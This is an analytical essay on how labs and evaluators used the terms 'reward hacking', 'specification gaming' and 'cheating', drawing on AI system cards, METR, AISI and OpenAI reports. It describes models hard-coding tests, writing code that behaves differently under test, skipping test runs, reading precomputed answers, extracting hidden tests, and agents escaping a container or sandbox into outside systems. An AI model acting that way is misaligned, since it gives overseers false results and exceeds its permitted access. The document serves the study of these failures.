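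*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) has "Multi-step Reward Hacking" in its subtitle. Rohin Shah, the first author of DeepMind's 2022 post on goal misgeneralisation, helped plan the project and advised on it throughout. David Lindner was responsible for one of its test environments, which was built around test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. Lindner later co-wrote the 2026 paper that has "specification gaming" in its title. The same researchers could evidently work under either name, so it is hard to describe the terms as belonging to two separate camps.

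### DeepSeek-R1 and rule-based rewards

By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek was citing reward hacking as a reason for choosing one kind of reward over another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper the company has since revised, describes how it trained R1, a reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic.

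DeepSeek did not use neural reward models to train R1-Zero on mathematics and competition code. It explained that such models are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", and that retraining them would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. R1-Zero instead received one reward for a correct result and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. A program compared mathematical answers with the known solution and ran competition code against a set of test cases.

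DeepSeek did use reward models where it had no rule for scoring answers, for example to judge the helpfulness of general answers. The last stage of R1's training took 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because the researchers found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. They show a run in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, falls, the same kind of divergence that Gao and colleagues had measured with their gold model. R1-Zero, by contrast, trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, but it shows that DeepSeek trusted rule-based rewards more for long runs.

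A rule-based check removes a loophole in learned reward models, which may prefer a long or confident answer. The style of a program's explanation has no effect on whether `count_clashes` returns 2. The check also gives the same result for the same code, however far the language model has drifted from its original outputs.

The new loophole exists because a test suite checks only a sample of the cases a program must handle. By contrast, the check on a mathematics problem with one numerical answer covers everything the question asked for, although a model can still reach the right number by bad reasoning. Gao and colleagues had noted that overfitting is a case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples, and the lookup table is an extreme example of such overfitting.

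For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used competition problems with hidden test cases, which a model cannot simply copy into its code. For other training data, the researchers had to make their own tests for problems from two competition sites. They asked a language model to write programs that generated test inputs. They then used correct human submissions to throw out invalid tests, and kept sets of tests that caught faulty submissions.

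The training data also included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, each with faulty code and unit tests that the code failed. If a model can read the tests, it can again hard-code their answers. DeepSeek had not yet used large-scale reinforcement learning extensively on software engineering tasks because running the checks took too long. R1 also could not use tools, whereas a coding agent with tools may be able to change the checks as well as exploit what they leave out.

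## Anthropic's papers and system cards, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic used both terms prominently within a year. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues), a paper its researchers published in June 2024 on reward tampering by language models, uses "specification gaming" for the wider class of behaviour. Leike and colleagues had classed reward tampering as "reward hacking" in 2018, so the Anthropic researchers chose DeepMind's later term over an existing one. One paper doesn't show what the whole company preferred, though, and eight months later Anthropic used other words to describe test cheating by one of its own products.

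### Claude 3.7 Sonnet: a cause and a behaviour

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, covers test cheating in a short section called "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests", a title that readers can understand without knowing about reinforcement learning. In tools such as Claude Code, the model occasionally hard-coded the values a test expected, or rewrote the test to match its code's output. It usually wrote and debugged several general solutions first. It turned to special cases when it couldn't find a general solution, when the tests made conflicting demands, or when a general solution didn't handle a few edge cases. It often marked the special case with a comment.

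The section uses "reward hacking" once, in quotation marks. Anthropic writes that the special-casing "emerged as a result of" reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Read strictly, this means the reward hacking happened during training, and the special-casing that a user later finds in her project is a result of it.

Anthropic had some evidence for this account. Automated classifiers found the model special-casing tests in transcripts from training, a habit that user testing had missed because it is rare in normal use. The transcripts alone don't show that the reward made the habit stronger, and the section reports no experiment that would, such as training a second model against better tests.

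Elsewhere in the card, "reward hacking" means the behaviour itself. In the abstract, Anthropic says it will discuss "reward hacking issues in agentic contexts". Anthropic also includes the term in a list of worrying signs to look for in the model's reasoning, and explains it there as solving a task in a clearly unintended way. Anthropic used another Claude model to check the reasoning in 9,833 conversations for these signs. It found no reward hacking, though it had first noticed some reward hacking through this kind of monitoring.

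The list puts reward hacking under plans to take harmful actions, next to expressing harmful views. Amodei and colleagues judged it less harshly in 2016, writing that an agent exploiting a bug in its reward function is following a valid strategy from its own point of view.

The same card also uses the term in a context even further from training. Anthropic tested whether the model acknowledges, in its written reasoning, what influenced its answers. Researchers asked it multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a clue pointing to a particular answer. When the clue changed the model's answer to the one it pointed to, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the clue. The card gives the label "reward hacking" to one type of clue, a snippet of grading code that accepted only answer A.

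The model's reasoning never acknowledged the grading code, so it scored 0.00 on both sets of questions. For a clue presented as information from unauthorised access, the scores were 0.52 and 0.42. The result matters to anyone who hopes to catch test cheating by reading a model's reasoning. It also shows how loosely Anthropic was already using the term "reward hacking", since the model in this experiment read an answer from a piece of code and didn't need to receive a reward.

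Anthropic put quotation marks around "reward hacking" both where it names a cause in training and in the list of worrying signs, where it names a behaviour, so the marks don't show which sense was meant. The abstract and the table of clues omit them. Anthropic doesn't seem to have had a settled usage in February 2025, and "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests" may have been the clearest description available.

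### The Claude 4 chapter

Anthropic's May 2025 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a chapter called "Reward hacking". It opens by defining the term as when a model finds a way to maximise its rewards that "technically satisfies the rules of the task, but violates the intended purpose". Its examples are hard-coding and special-casing to pass tests.

Apart from its mention of rewards, this definition is nearly the same as DeepMind's 2020 definition of specification gaming. So when Anthropic took up the older name, "reward hacking", it used it for an idea close to DeepMind's rather than a narrower one. The mention of rewards also has little effect on what Anthropic counted, because its classifiers look for tricks such as hard-coding in the model's output, which are visible whether or not there is a reward.

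The chapter gives no reason for the name, and neither do the matching sections in the cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reason may have been practical. Anthropic had started publishing measurements between February and May, and a table of rates needs short column headings. The chapter's headings, "classifier hack rate" and "hidden test hack rate", fit more easily than anything built from "excessive focus on passing tests". This is only a guess, and "gaming rate" would have fitted just as well. The chapter also mentions "task-gaming rates" and a model that "games" the task, so DeepMind's verb remained in use under the "reward hacking" heading.

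In this chapter, training is still the cause of reward hacking, even though the term now names the behaviour. Anthropic added monitoring during training, taught human reviewers to recognise reward hacks in its coding environments, and made the reward harder to exploit. It also changed the instructions in those environments to make them "more consistent with the reward signal", which DeepMind's researchers would have called correcting the specification. The change suggests that some environments had rewarded something other than what their instructions described.

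### What Anthropic counted as a hack

The chapter's examples come from coding tasks. In one, Claude Opus 4 had to record the size of expressions in a query-parsing library. A test expected a size of 10 for one input, and the model could not work out why. After repeated failures, it wrote a branch that set the size to 10 for that input. It commented "This is clearly a hack", tried a few more times to find a better pattern, and then submitted the branch anyway.

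In another case, Claude Opus 4 had to lay out text for a console display, but the tests contradicted the written description of the function. The model noticed the contradiction and tried to satisfy both the tests and the description. It eventually built a special object, which it named `TestCompatibleCanvas`, that passed the failing test by returning text prepared in advance.

The most elaborate case involved a check on software version numbers. A test expected the function to reject "2.3.4.5" for having more than four places, although it has exactly four. Claude Opus 4 identified the test as wrong, then wrote code that checked which functions were running and raised the expected error only if the faulty test was among them. This probably does users less harm than a simpler hack would, because the special case doesn't affect the valid version number outside the test. But the code behaves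 differently when it is being tested, which would be much more worrying in an important program.

"Specification gaming" is an awkward name for the display and version-number cases, for a reason that doesn't apply to the lookup table. Each task contained two conflicting specifications, a correct description and a faulty test, and the model followed the test. "Reward hacking" at least indicates that the model followed the one that produces a score. But a programmer who tells an agent that the tests must pass has made the test part of the request, and the agent may reasonably treat passing them as mandatory.

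Anthropic counts special-casing a test as reward hacking even when the model discloses it. In the integral task with the planted error, Claude Opus 4 told the user that the expected value looked wrong and that it had added a special case to make the test pass. Anthropic describes this as more transparent than what Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but still as an example of reward hacking. When the request also told Claude Opus 4 not to hard-code and to report incorrect tests, it reported the error and did not add the special case.

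The chapter also extends the term beyond tests. When Claude Opus 4 realised that a task was impossible, it sometimes wrote a plausible-looking solution without mentioning the problem. Such an answer might impress a hurried reader, but there may be no test for it to pass. Gabor and colleagues count only certain kinds of test exploitation, so they would need a different category for it.

### How Anthropic measured it, and a correction

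Anthropic reported six rates for each model, from three kinds of test. The first used difficult coding problems chosen from the training data, which Anthropic confirmed had reasonable solutions without hard-coding. It scored the answers with both a classifier and hidden tests. The second used the impossible tasks, once with a plain request and once with instructions against hard-coding. The remaining rates came from two of Anthropic's training environments.

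The coding problems favour the new models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, because Anthropic picked problems that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had shown some tendency to game. According to the classifier, the rate of gaming was 44% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 9% for Claude Opus 4 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4. A fairer comparison would also have included problems on which the new models cheated, and Anthropic later added some.

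The two ways of scoring these problems also disagree. Hidden tests gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a rate of 23%, about half the classifier's figure, and Claude Sonnet 4 a rate of 12%, three times the classifier's figure. This is probably because they detect different things. A sound general method with one special case added at the end can pass the hidden tests, but a classifier reading the code will detect the special case. Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests can also fail programs that don't cheat.

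Some of the published figures were wrong. Anthropic originally reported in the card that instructions against hard-coding cut Claude Opus 4's rate on the impossible tasks from 47% to 5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 45% to 10%. In August 2025 it published corrected figures in the document for the next model, and on 2 September it added them to the Claude 4 card. The corrected rates with the instructions were 19% for Claude Opus 4 and 7% for Claude Sonnet 4. The rates without the instructions rose to 51% for both models, an increase Anthropic attributes to a larger sample.

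The correction overturns one of the card's conclusions. Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4 might be easier to steer than Claude Sonnet 4, because instructions reduced its hacking more than 9-fold, compared with 4.5-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. On the corrected figures, the reduction is about 2.7-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 7.3-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. The caption under the corrected table still gives the old ratios and conclusion.

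Anthropic's headline figure, an average reduction of 67% for Claude Opus 4 compared with Claude Sonnet 3.7, also seems to be out of date. A plain average of the six original rates gives about 68%, close to that figure, but the corrected rates give about 61%. The general finding still holds because both new models cheated much less than the old one on most of these tests.

### The definition loses its rewards

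Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* for Claude Opus 4.1, published in August 2025, drops rewards from the definition of reward hacking. It defines the term as a workaround or loophole that "satisfies the letter, if not the full intended spirit" of a task, a definition that could also serve for "specification gaming."

On the same tests, Claude Opus 4.1 had the same average rate of reward hacking as Claude Opus 4, with a few small increases, such as from 9% to 12% on the chosen coding problems. Anthropic inferred from these increases that the new model might be somewhat more likely to hack "in deployment settings", where people use the finished product. By this point, "reward hacking" plainly covered what a model did while working for users, even if nothing was being rewarded.

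Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September, describes reward hacking as finding shortcuts that technically satisfy a task's requirements but not its full intended spirit. Anthropic adds that it is particularly concerned about models that are told to respect certain constraints and "actively decide to ignore those instructions". This behavior doesn't fit the definition very well, since a model that ignores an explicit constraint has not technically satisfied the requirements.

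| Card | Section title | What "reward hacking" refers to | Published rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Excessive Focus on Passing Tests | In this section, the cause of special-casing, during training | None in this section |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Reward hacking | Maximising rewards within the rules of a task but against its purpose | Six per model |
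| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Reward hacking | Satisfying the letter of a task but not its full spirit | The same six |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Reward hacking | Technically satisfying a task's requirements but not its full spirit | Five, from revised tests |

Anthropic had by then made the tests harsher. It added coding problems on which Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had cheated, and it replaced the hidden tests with altered versions of the visible ones. It kept the impossible tasks but ran them in a simpler set-up outside Claude Code, which made it easier to control the instructions and compare models. Some elements of Claude Code had made models less likely to cheat, so cheating rates on these tasks rose sharply without those elements. Each cell in the table below gives the rate without instructions against cheating, then the rate with them.

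| Model | As published in May 2025 | As corrected, August and September 2025 | In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78%, 80% | 78%, 80% | 85%, 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45%, 10% | 51%, 7% | 70%, 28% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 47%, 5% | 51%, 19% | 85%, 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 52%, 18% | 80%, 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 53%, 20% |

Claude Opus 4's hack rate without instructions rose from 51% in May to 85% in September, although the model and the problems were the same. A hack rate evidently depends as much on the surrounding software and the wording of the request as on the model. Anthropic warns readers to compare models only within a single system card and to ignore the absolute numbers. It adds that the tests are meant to provoke cheating and do not measure how often it happens in real use.

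Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in that card. Averaged over all the tests, it hacked roughly half as often as the other Claude 4 models and a quarter as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7. On the coding problems, which again included some chosen because earlier models had failed on them, the hacking rate measured by the classifier fell to 1%, from 14% for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic writes that the new model was half as likely to cheat by default on the impossible tasks, but this overstates the drop, which was to 53% from between 70% and 85%.

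The name also began to cover milder faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hard-coded less than its predecessors, but it worked around bugs instead of fixing them and wrote tests that checked a mock, which is a stand-in for part of a program, rather than the real code. Anthropic describes the model's tendency to be overconfident and not self-critical enough when coding as a subtler sort of "task-gaming", but says it had no reliable way to measure how common this was. A programmer can be overconfident without exploiting anything, so including overconfidence makes it hard to say which coding mistakes the name doesn't cover.

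In the same card, Anthropic cites the paper by Denison and colleagues in the chapter on alignment rather than the one on reward hacking. The paper is the reference for "reward seeking", which Anthropic lists among problems such as hidden goals and attempts to conceal dangerous abilities. This placement suggests a distinction between seeking reward as a motive and reward hacking as a behaviour. A model might hard-code a test because training made that a habit, without representing reward as a goal. Anthropic does not state this distinction, but it would explain why a company that used "reward hacking" so freely still wanted a separate term for the motive.

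### A loophole that lost points

Anthropic's launch post for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, contains perhaps the clearest sign of how far the name "reward hacking" had spread. On a customer-service benchmark, the model helped a customer by finding an indirect way around a policy that restricted modifications. The benchmark scored the attempt as a failure because its designers had not anticipated this solution. Anthropic praised it as creative problem solving, but added that in other contexts, getting around intended constraints like this "could count as reward hacking". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of the model and its system card.

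The model followed the wording of a policy and defeated its purpose, which is about as close to the literal meaning of specification gaming as a real case is likely to get. It also lost points by doing so, which would make it a bad example of reward hacking if "reward" had to refer to the score. In the post, Anthropic still uses the term "reward hacking", which it explains as models gaming "rules or objectives in unintended ways".

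The passage also shows that the new name did not make intent any easier to judge. Anthropic considered the model's behaviour ingenious, although the benchmark's designers had not allowed for it, much as DeepMind's researchers had not wanted to count AlphaGo's Move 37 as specification gaming. The remedy in this case was a better specification. According to the system card, Anthropic could remove the behaviour by stating in the policy that it was meant to prevent every route to a modification, including indirect ones.

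### Reward hacking as a cause of worse behaviour

The older sense of reward hacking, as something that happens in training and has consequences later, remained in use. In the same month Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. "Emergent misalignment" is harmful behaviour that spreads well beyond what a model learned in training, and "production RL" is the reinforcement learning a developer uses for its actual products. The researchers trained an experimental model on real coding environments from Claude's development. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

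Like the sentence in the February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, the title presents reward hacking in training as the cause of some later behaviour. In the card, reward hacking explained why a coding assistant might return a fixed value when a test expected it, but by November it was supposed to explain sabotage, which is far more serious.

"Reward" is arguably the right word here, because the claim is about what a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. A name that referred only to a badly written objective would leave out the reward. The claim would make much less sense for the customer-service case, where the model exploited a loophole in a policy and got a lower score for it on the benchmark. So within one month Anthropic used "reward hacking" for both a process in training and a clever reading of a rule.

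The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 mentions an "inoculation prompt" that encouraged the model to maximise its performance on objective grading criteria. The name suggests that the prompt was meant to protect the model against some side effect of training. A model that exploits a weak test under such a prompt is arguably following its instructions. Its developers could still call the result reward hacking, because the test rewarded something they didn't want.

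### From a chapter to a routine measurement

After the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, reward hacking no longer had its own chapter. The Claude Opus 4.5 card covers it in a subsection, alongside subsections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute and on the model's welfare. In February 2026, the abstract of the Claude Opus 4.6 card listed it as one part of the alignment assessment, together with sabotage and the model's awareness that it is being tested. A year earlier, Anthropic had introduced the term to explain an odd coding habit. Now it used the term without quotation marks or a definition, expecting readers of the abstract to know it.

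Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, gives the model's reward hacking rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5% without instructions against cheating and 20.0% with them, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Because of the 2025 revisions, these figures are not reliably comparable with those in the earlier cards.

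Anthropic had also begun to run impossible tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 13.3% of these without instructions not to cheat and 3.8% with them. The instructions seem to have increased cheating by Claude Opus 4.6, from 24.0% to 31.6%. That difference could be noise, but telling a model not to cheat is still not a dependable fix. The new tests also extend Anthropic's measure of reward hacking beyond code to actions such as clicking.

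The summary lists other misbehaviour by Claude Mythos Preview that has even less to do with tests. The model sometimes reinterpreted a problem without telling anyone, made up input data, or cited sources it had not consulted. It also argued its way around explicit constraints "on narrow semantic grounds". This last behaviour relies only on the wording of the constraint, and in 2020 only DeepMind's term, "specification gaming", had a definition that clearly covered it.

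Outside readers have nevertheless continued to treat reward hacking as a training issue. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026) calls it the central problem of reinforcement learning for language models. Jian Hu compiled this English version in April 2026 from a Chinese post by Jiacai Liu that reviews Anthropic's cards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview. The emphasis on training is a fair reading of the sentence in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card. It fits the later cards less well, because many of their highest rates come from impossible tasks that Anthropic originally designed to look like user requests.

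## OpenAI's and METR's reports on reasoning models

Anthropic wrote impossible tasks to see whether its models would cheat. OpenAI came across one by accident in 2024 while testing o1-preview, an early version of its o1 reasoning model. OpenAI reported what happened under a heading that included the words "Reward Hacking", eight months before Anthropic devoted a chapter to the term.

### A broken test in the o1 system card

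The task was a capture-the-flag challenge, a common computer security exercise in which the competitor breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and reads a secret string of text, the flag, as proof of the break-in. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, September 2024) explains that the vulnerable program should have been running in a container, an isolated environment on a host machine. A bug stopped the container from starting, so there was nothing to break into.

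o1-preview scanned the network to find out why it couldn't connect, and discovered that a misconfiguration had left the host's container controls open to it. It located the broken container and briefly tried to fix it. When that failed, it started a new copy of the container with a command that printed the flag, and read the flag in the logs. The version of o1-preview that did this lacked the extra safety training that OpenAI gave the released one.

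In the text under the heading, OpenAI puts "reward hacking" in quotation marks and applies it to cases where the model "found an easier way to accomplish goals" in tasks that were underspecified or that bugs should have made impossible. OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention reward. DeepMind's term, "specification gaming", would have fit the underspecified tasks at least as well, and probably the broken container too, since DeepMind's 2020 post counted the environment as part of the specification.

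The same tests contain shortcuts that OpenAI did not call reward hacking. OpenAI notes that the contest organisers had not foreseen most of the solutions found by o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. The organisers of one challenge expected competitors to need an advanced Python technique, but a simple one worked. That is also an easier way to accomplish a goal, and OpenAI counted it as a success. Presumably the difference is that the simple technique still defeated the program the challenge was about, whereas the model with the broken container bypassed the one in its challenge.

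OpenAI called the container case benign and within the range of ordinary system administration. But it also saw elements of power seeking, because the model gained access to the host when its original goal proved impossible. A human engineer might be thanked for doing the same thing. Whether it was cheating depends on whether the model should have understood that the broken container was the only permitted target.

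Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI applies the term to training, writing that deception could emerge from models "reward hacking during the RLHF alignment step", for example if training to satisfy users made their answers too agreeable. OpenAI puts quotation marks around the term only where it describes behaviour in a test, which may mean that it regarded this as a looser use. If so, it soon stopped marking the difference. In the December card for the full o1 model, OpenAI wrote, without quotation marks around the term, that it had not observed the reward hacking on cybersecurity tasks that it had seen with o1-preview.

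### Test exploits during OpenAI's training

In March 2025, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported test cheating that occurred during reinforcement learning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* defines reward hacking as misbehaviour that results from flaws or misspecifications in an AI system's learning objectives. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had given a similar explanation in 2020, when they blamed misspecification of the task. Leo Gao, one of Baker's co-authors, had put "specification gaming" first in his 2022 paper on overoptimisation, but the 2025 paper used the older term, "reward hacking".

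Baker and colleagues describe two exploits that a model found while training on coding tasks. In one, its code exited with a success code before all the unit tests had run. In the other, its code raised an exception that made the testing framework skip the tests. Both exploits worked across the training environments, not just on a single problem with a badly written test.

An exploit like the first would make the lookup table for `count_clashes` unnecessary. One line that ended the program would earn the reward of 1.0 on this task and the next. Training would therefore strengthen this one trick much faster than it could teach the model to memorise the answers to thousands of separate tests. These cases fit every definition of reward hacking given so far, including the strictest, because a reward function rewarded the behaviour and training then made it more common.

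### METR's post of June 2025

Three months later, METR published a post on reward hacking, based on running finished models from several developers on tasks in software development and AI research. It could not observe the models' training as OpenAI had. Most of the examples come from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that METR had tested before its release.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The scoring code timed the kernel and compared its output with a correct answer. o3 wrote code that searched the running program's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the graphics processor to finish, so the code appeared to produce the right output almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention,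 and it answered "no" every time.

METR treats a model's awareness that its behavior is unintended as the main difference from older cases. The CoastRunners boat had no concept of a race, so it couldn't have had that awareness. On many tasks, o3 could say when asked that its actions weren't what the user wanted, but on others it consistently said they were.

How often o3 reward hacked depended heavily on the set of tasks. On HCAST, a collection of software tasks that agents carry out on their own, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems, the rate was about 30%, more than 43 times as high. On one RE-Bench task, METR eventually found reward hacking in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted o3 to try.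 The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran the agents on them with different supporting software.

RE-Bench scores have no fixed ceiling, so METR staff looked for cheating by reading the runs with suspiciously high scores. When they found cheating, they read every other run on the same type of task and found many more attempts, including failed ones. This method does not work on HCAST, where no score can exceed 1 and many tasks are pass or fail, so METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the transcripts and flag suspicious runs for staff to review.

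To compare the two methods, METR applied both to RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model. Both found the same two cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also flagged two that the search for high scores missed, and the search found one that Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed. Neither method found all five cases, so METR warns that its figures may be significant underestimates.

METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for the agent "cheating or finding 'hacky' and unintended ways to get a high score". The instructions never mention reward hacking. METR applied that term afterwards to the results, which it published as the rate of reward hacking on HCAST.

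METR also tried telling o3 not to reward hack. On one RE-Bench task, it added different instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times, counting how often o3's first response contained a plan to reward hack. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces some of the results. o3 planned to reward hack in 16 of 20 runs (80%) with the original prompt and 19 of 20 (95%) when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. This difference is too small to be good evidence that the request made things worse, but the results are fairly good evidence that it didn't help much.

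### The footnote

METR says in the first footnote of the post that it follows the common practice of using "reward hacking" for any way in which models "cheat" on tasks. It warns that the model "doesn't receive any reward corresponding to its scores on our evaluations".

According to the footnote, a model's behaviour in the evaluation is evidence of how it was trained. Cheating brought higher reward during training, so the model learned to cheat, and the habit carried over to METR's tasks, which presumably resemble the training tasks. On this account, "reward" refers to a number that another program computed months earlier, and the lookup table in a benchmark is a result of reward hacking during training.

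The first step is an inference, because METR could not see how OpenAI had trained o3. The exploits that Baker and colleagues reported make it plausible, since they show that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded this kind of cheating. They don't show that those rewards caused any particular case of cheating on METR's tasks, and a model could in principle learn to cheat without such rewards.

METR did not entirely keep to its own convention either. In one task, o3 had to build a system that solves programming-contest problems in Rust. The model often wrongly assumed that it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because reward hacking in training might have instilled the behaviour, but admitted it was "not clear" whether trying to read answers that don't exist is really cheating. If "reward hacking" meant only cheating on a task, METR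 would have had to settle that question first.

METR had paid human experts to attempt the same tasks, with more money for better scores. They were the only participants rewarded for their results, yet METR knew of just one case in which a person exploited a task the way the models did. People did have easier ways to cheat, and on rare occasions someone failed to start the clock on time.

### Three time horizons for one model

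METR's later reports use the plain word "cheating" much more. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes improvements to the automated monitors METR uses "to catch cheating or deliberate underperformance". Four months later, cheating became the central problem in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. To estimate this, METR gives a model tasks for which it has an estimate of how long a skilled person would need, from a few minutes to a day. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not how long the model itself can keep running. A model with a horizon of ten hours might finish a ten-hour task, or fail at it, in 20 minutes.

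The calculation depends on whether each run succeeded. METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In the room-booking example, this would be a way to find out what the other 40 tests contain. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon under three rules.

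| Treatment of runs with cheating | What the figure measures | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | Success by permitted means, out of all runs | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | Success in the runs where METR detected no cheating | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Success by any means, out of all runs | Over 270 hours | None given |

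To see why the rules give such different answers, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three honestly, fails four honestly and cheats on the other three. If the evaluator counts the cheating as failure, the success rate is 30%. If the evaluator counts it as success, the rate is 60%, which puts the tasks within the model's 50% horizon. If the evaluator drops those attempts, the rate is 3/7, or about 43%.

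The first rule may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. The last rule credits it with abilities it never showed. Leaving the runs out removes all the data on several of the long tasks, because the model cheated in every run METR had of them. Without those tasks, METR can't tell whether the horizon is nearer 10 hours or 100, which is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours.

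METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It believed, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

In this post METR defines cheating as getting a better result through bugs in the test environment, or through methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. This covers much the same behaviour as the 2025 post but makes no claim about its cause. METR never calls the behaviour "reward hacking" here and doesn't explain the change. One possible reason is that METR had already said, in the footnote, that the older name could mislead. The purpose of the post may matter more. METR had to decide which runs to accept,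 and for that it needed a rule about permitted methods, not the model's training history.

### "Cheating" at the UK's AI Security Institute

Like METR, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) preferred the everyday word "cheating". In July 2026, it analysed its own cybersecurity tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action that reaches a goal through an unintended shortcut and is either outside the scope of a task or against its rules. It lists hard-coding the answers to programming tasks among the forms that others had already documented.

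Every model AISI checked attempted to cheat in at least some runs. More capable models did not consistently do so more, so AISI concluded, without calling the behaviour "reward hacking", that the details of training matter as well as ability.

One of its cases closely resembles the broken container in the o1 card. AISI had misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, but the attempt failed and set off a security alert. Both models responded to an impossible security test by targeting the systems that ran it, though o1-preview got its flag and the model AISI tested went well beyond the test network. OpenAI classified its case as reward hacking in 2024, and AISI classified this one as cheating.

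"Cheating" is an imperfect term too, because it normally implies that the cheater knows better. AISI writes that it applies the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent". It needed a qualification like this because, when asked, its models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The models also often gave no reasoning about the action before taking it, so in many cases AISI had little evidence of what they had understood.

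### The Hugging Face reports

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account on 26 August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published theirs the same day. Forlini (2026) covered both reports for Fortune in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The two reports are useful for comparing vocabulary because they describe the same events and were published at the same time.

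OpenAI still used "reward hacking". In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, under the heading "Reward hacking is a common problem in training and evaluations", OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and that this behaviour is known as reward hacking. It defines the term as finding an unintended way to an outcome that "earns reward" without completing the evaluation task as intended. The definition mentions both reward and evaluation but doesn't include METR's warning that the two usually occur at different times.

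OpenAI, however, reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating had earned reward, which METR had to infer in its footnote. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach the original program, copied it exactly, and was rewarded for the result. OpenAI reports that such behaviour became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. This is much better evidence for METR's two-step account than METR had in 2025, but it doesn't prove that the training caused the break-in, which OpenAI attributes to a combination of factors, including impossible tasks and messages between agents.

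OpenAI also treats the different names as interchangeable in this passage. To support its statement that reward hacking occurs in older systems and in all current leading models, it links to its 2016 post on CoastRunners and to AISI's article, neither of which uses that name for the behaviour.

The outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), use the terms "general-purpose cheats" and "cheating R&D" rather than "reward hacking" in the core takeaways of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a separate summary, Greenblatt writes that the agents developed "a universal cheat" within four hours.

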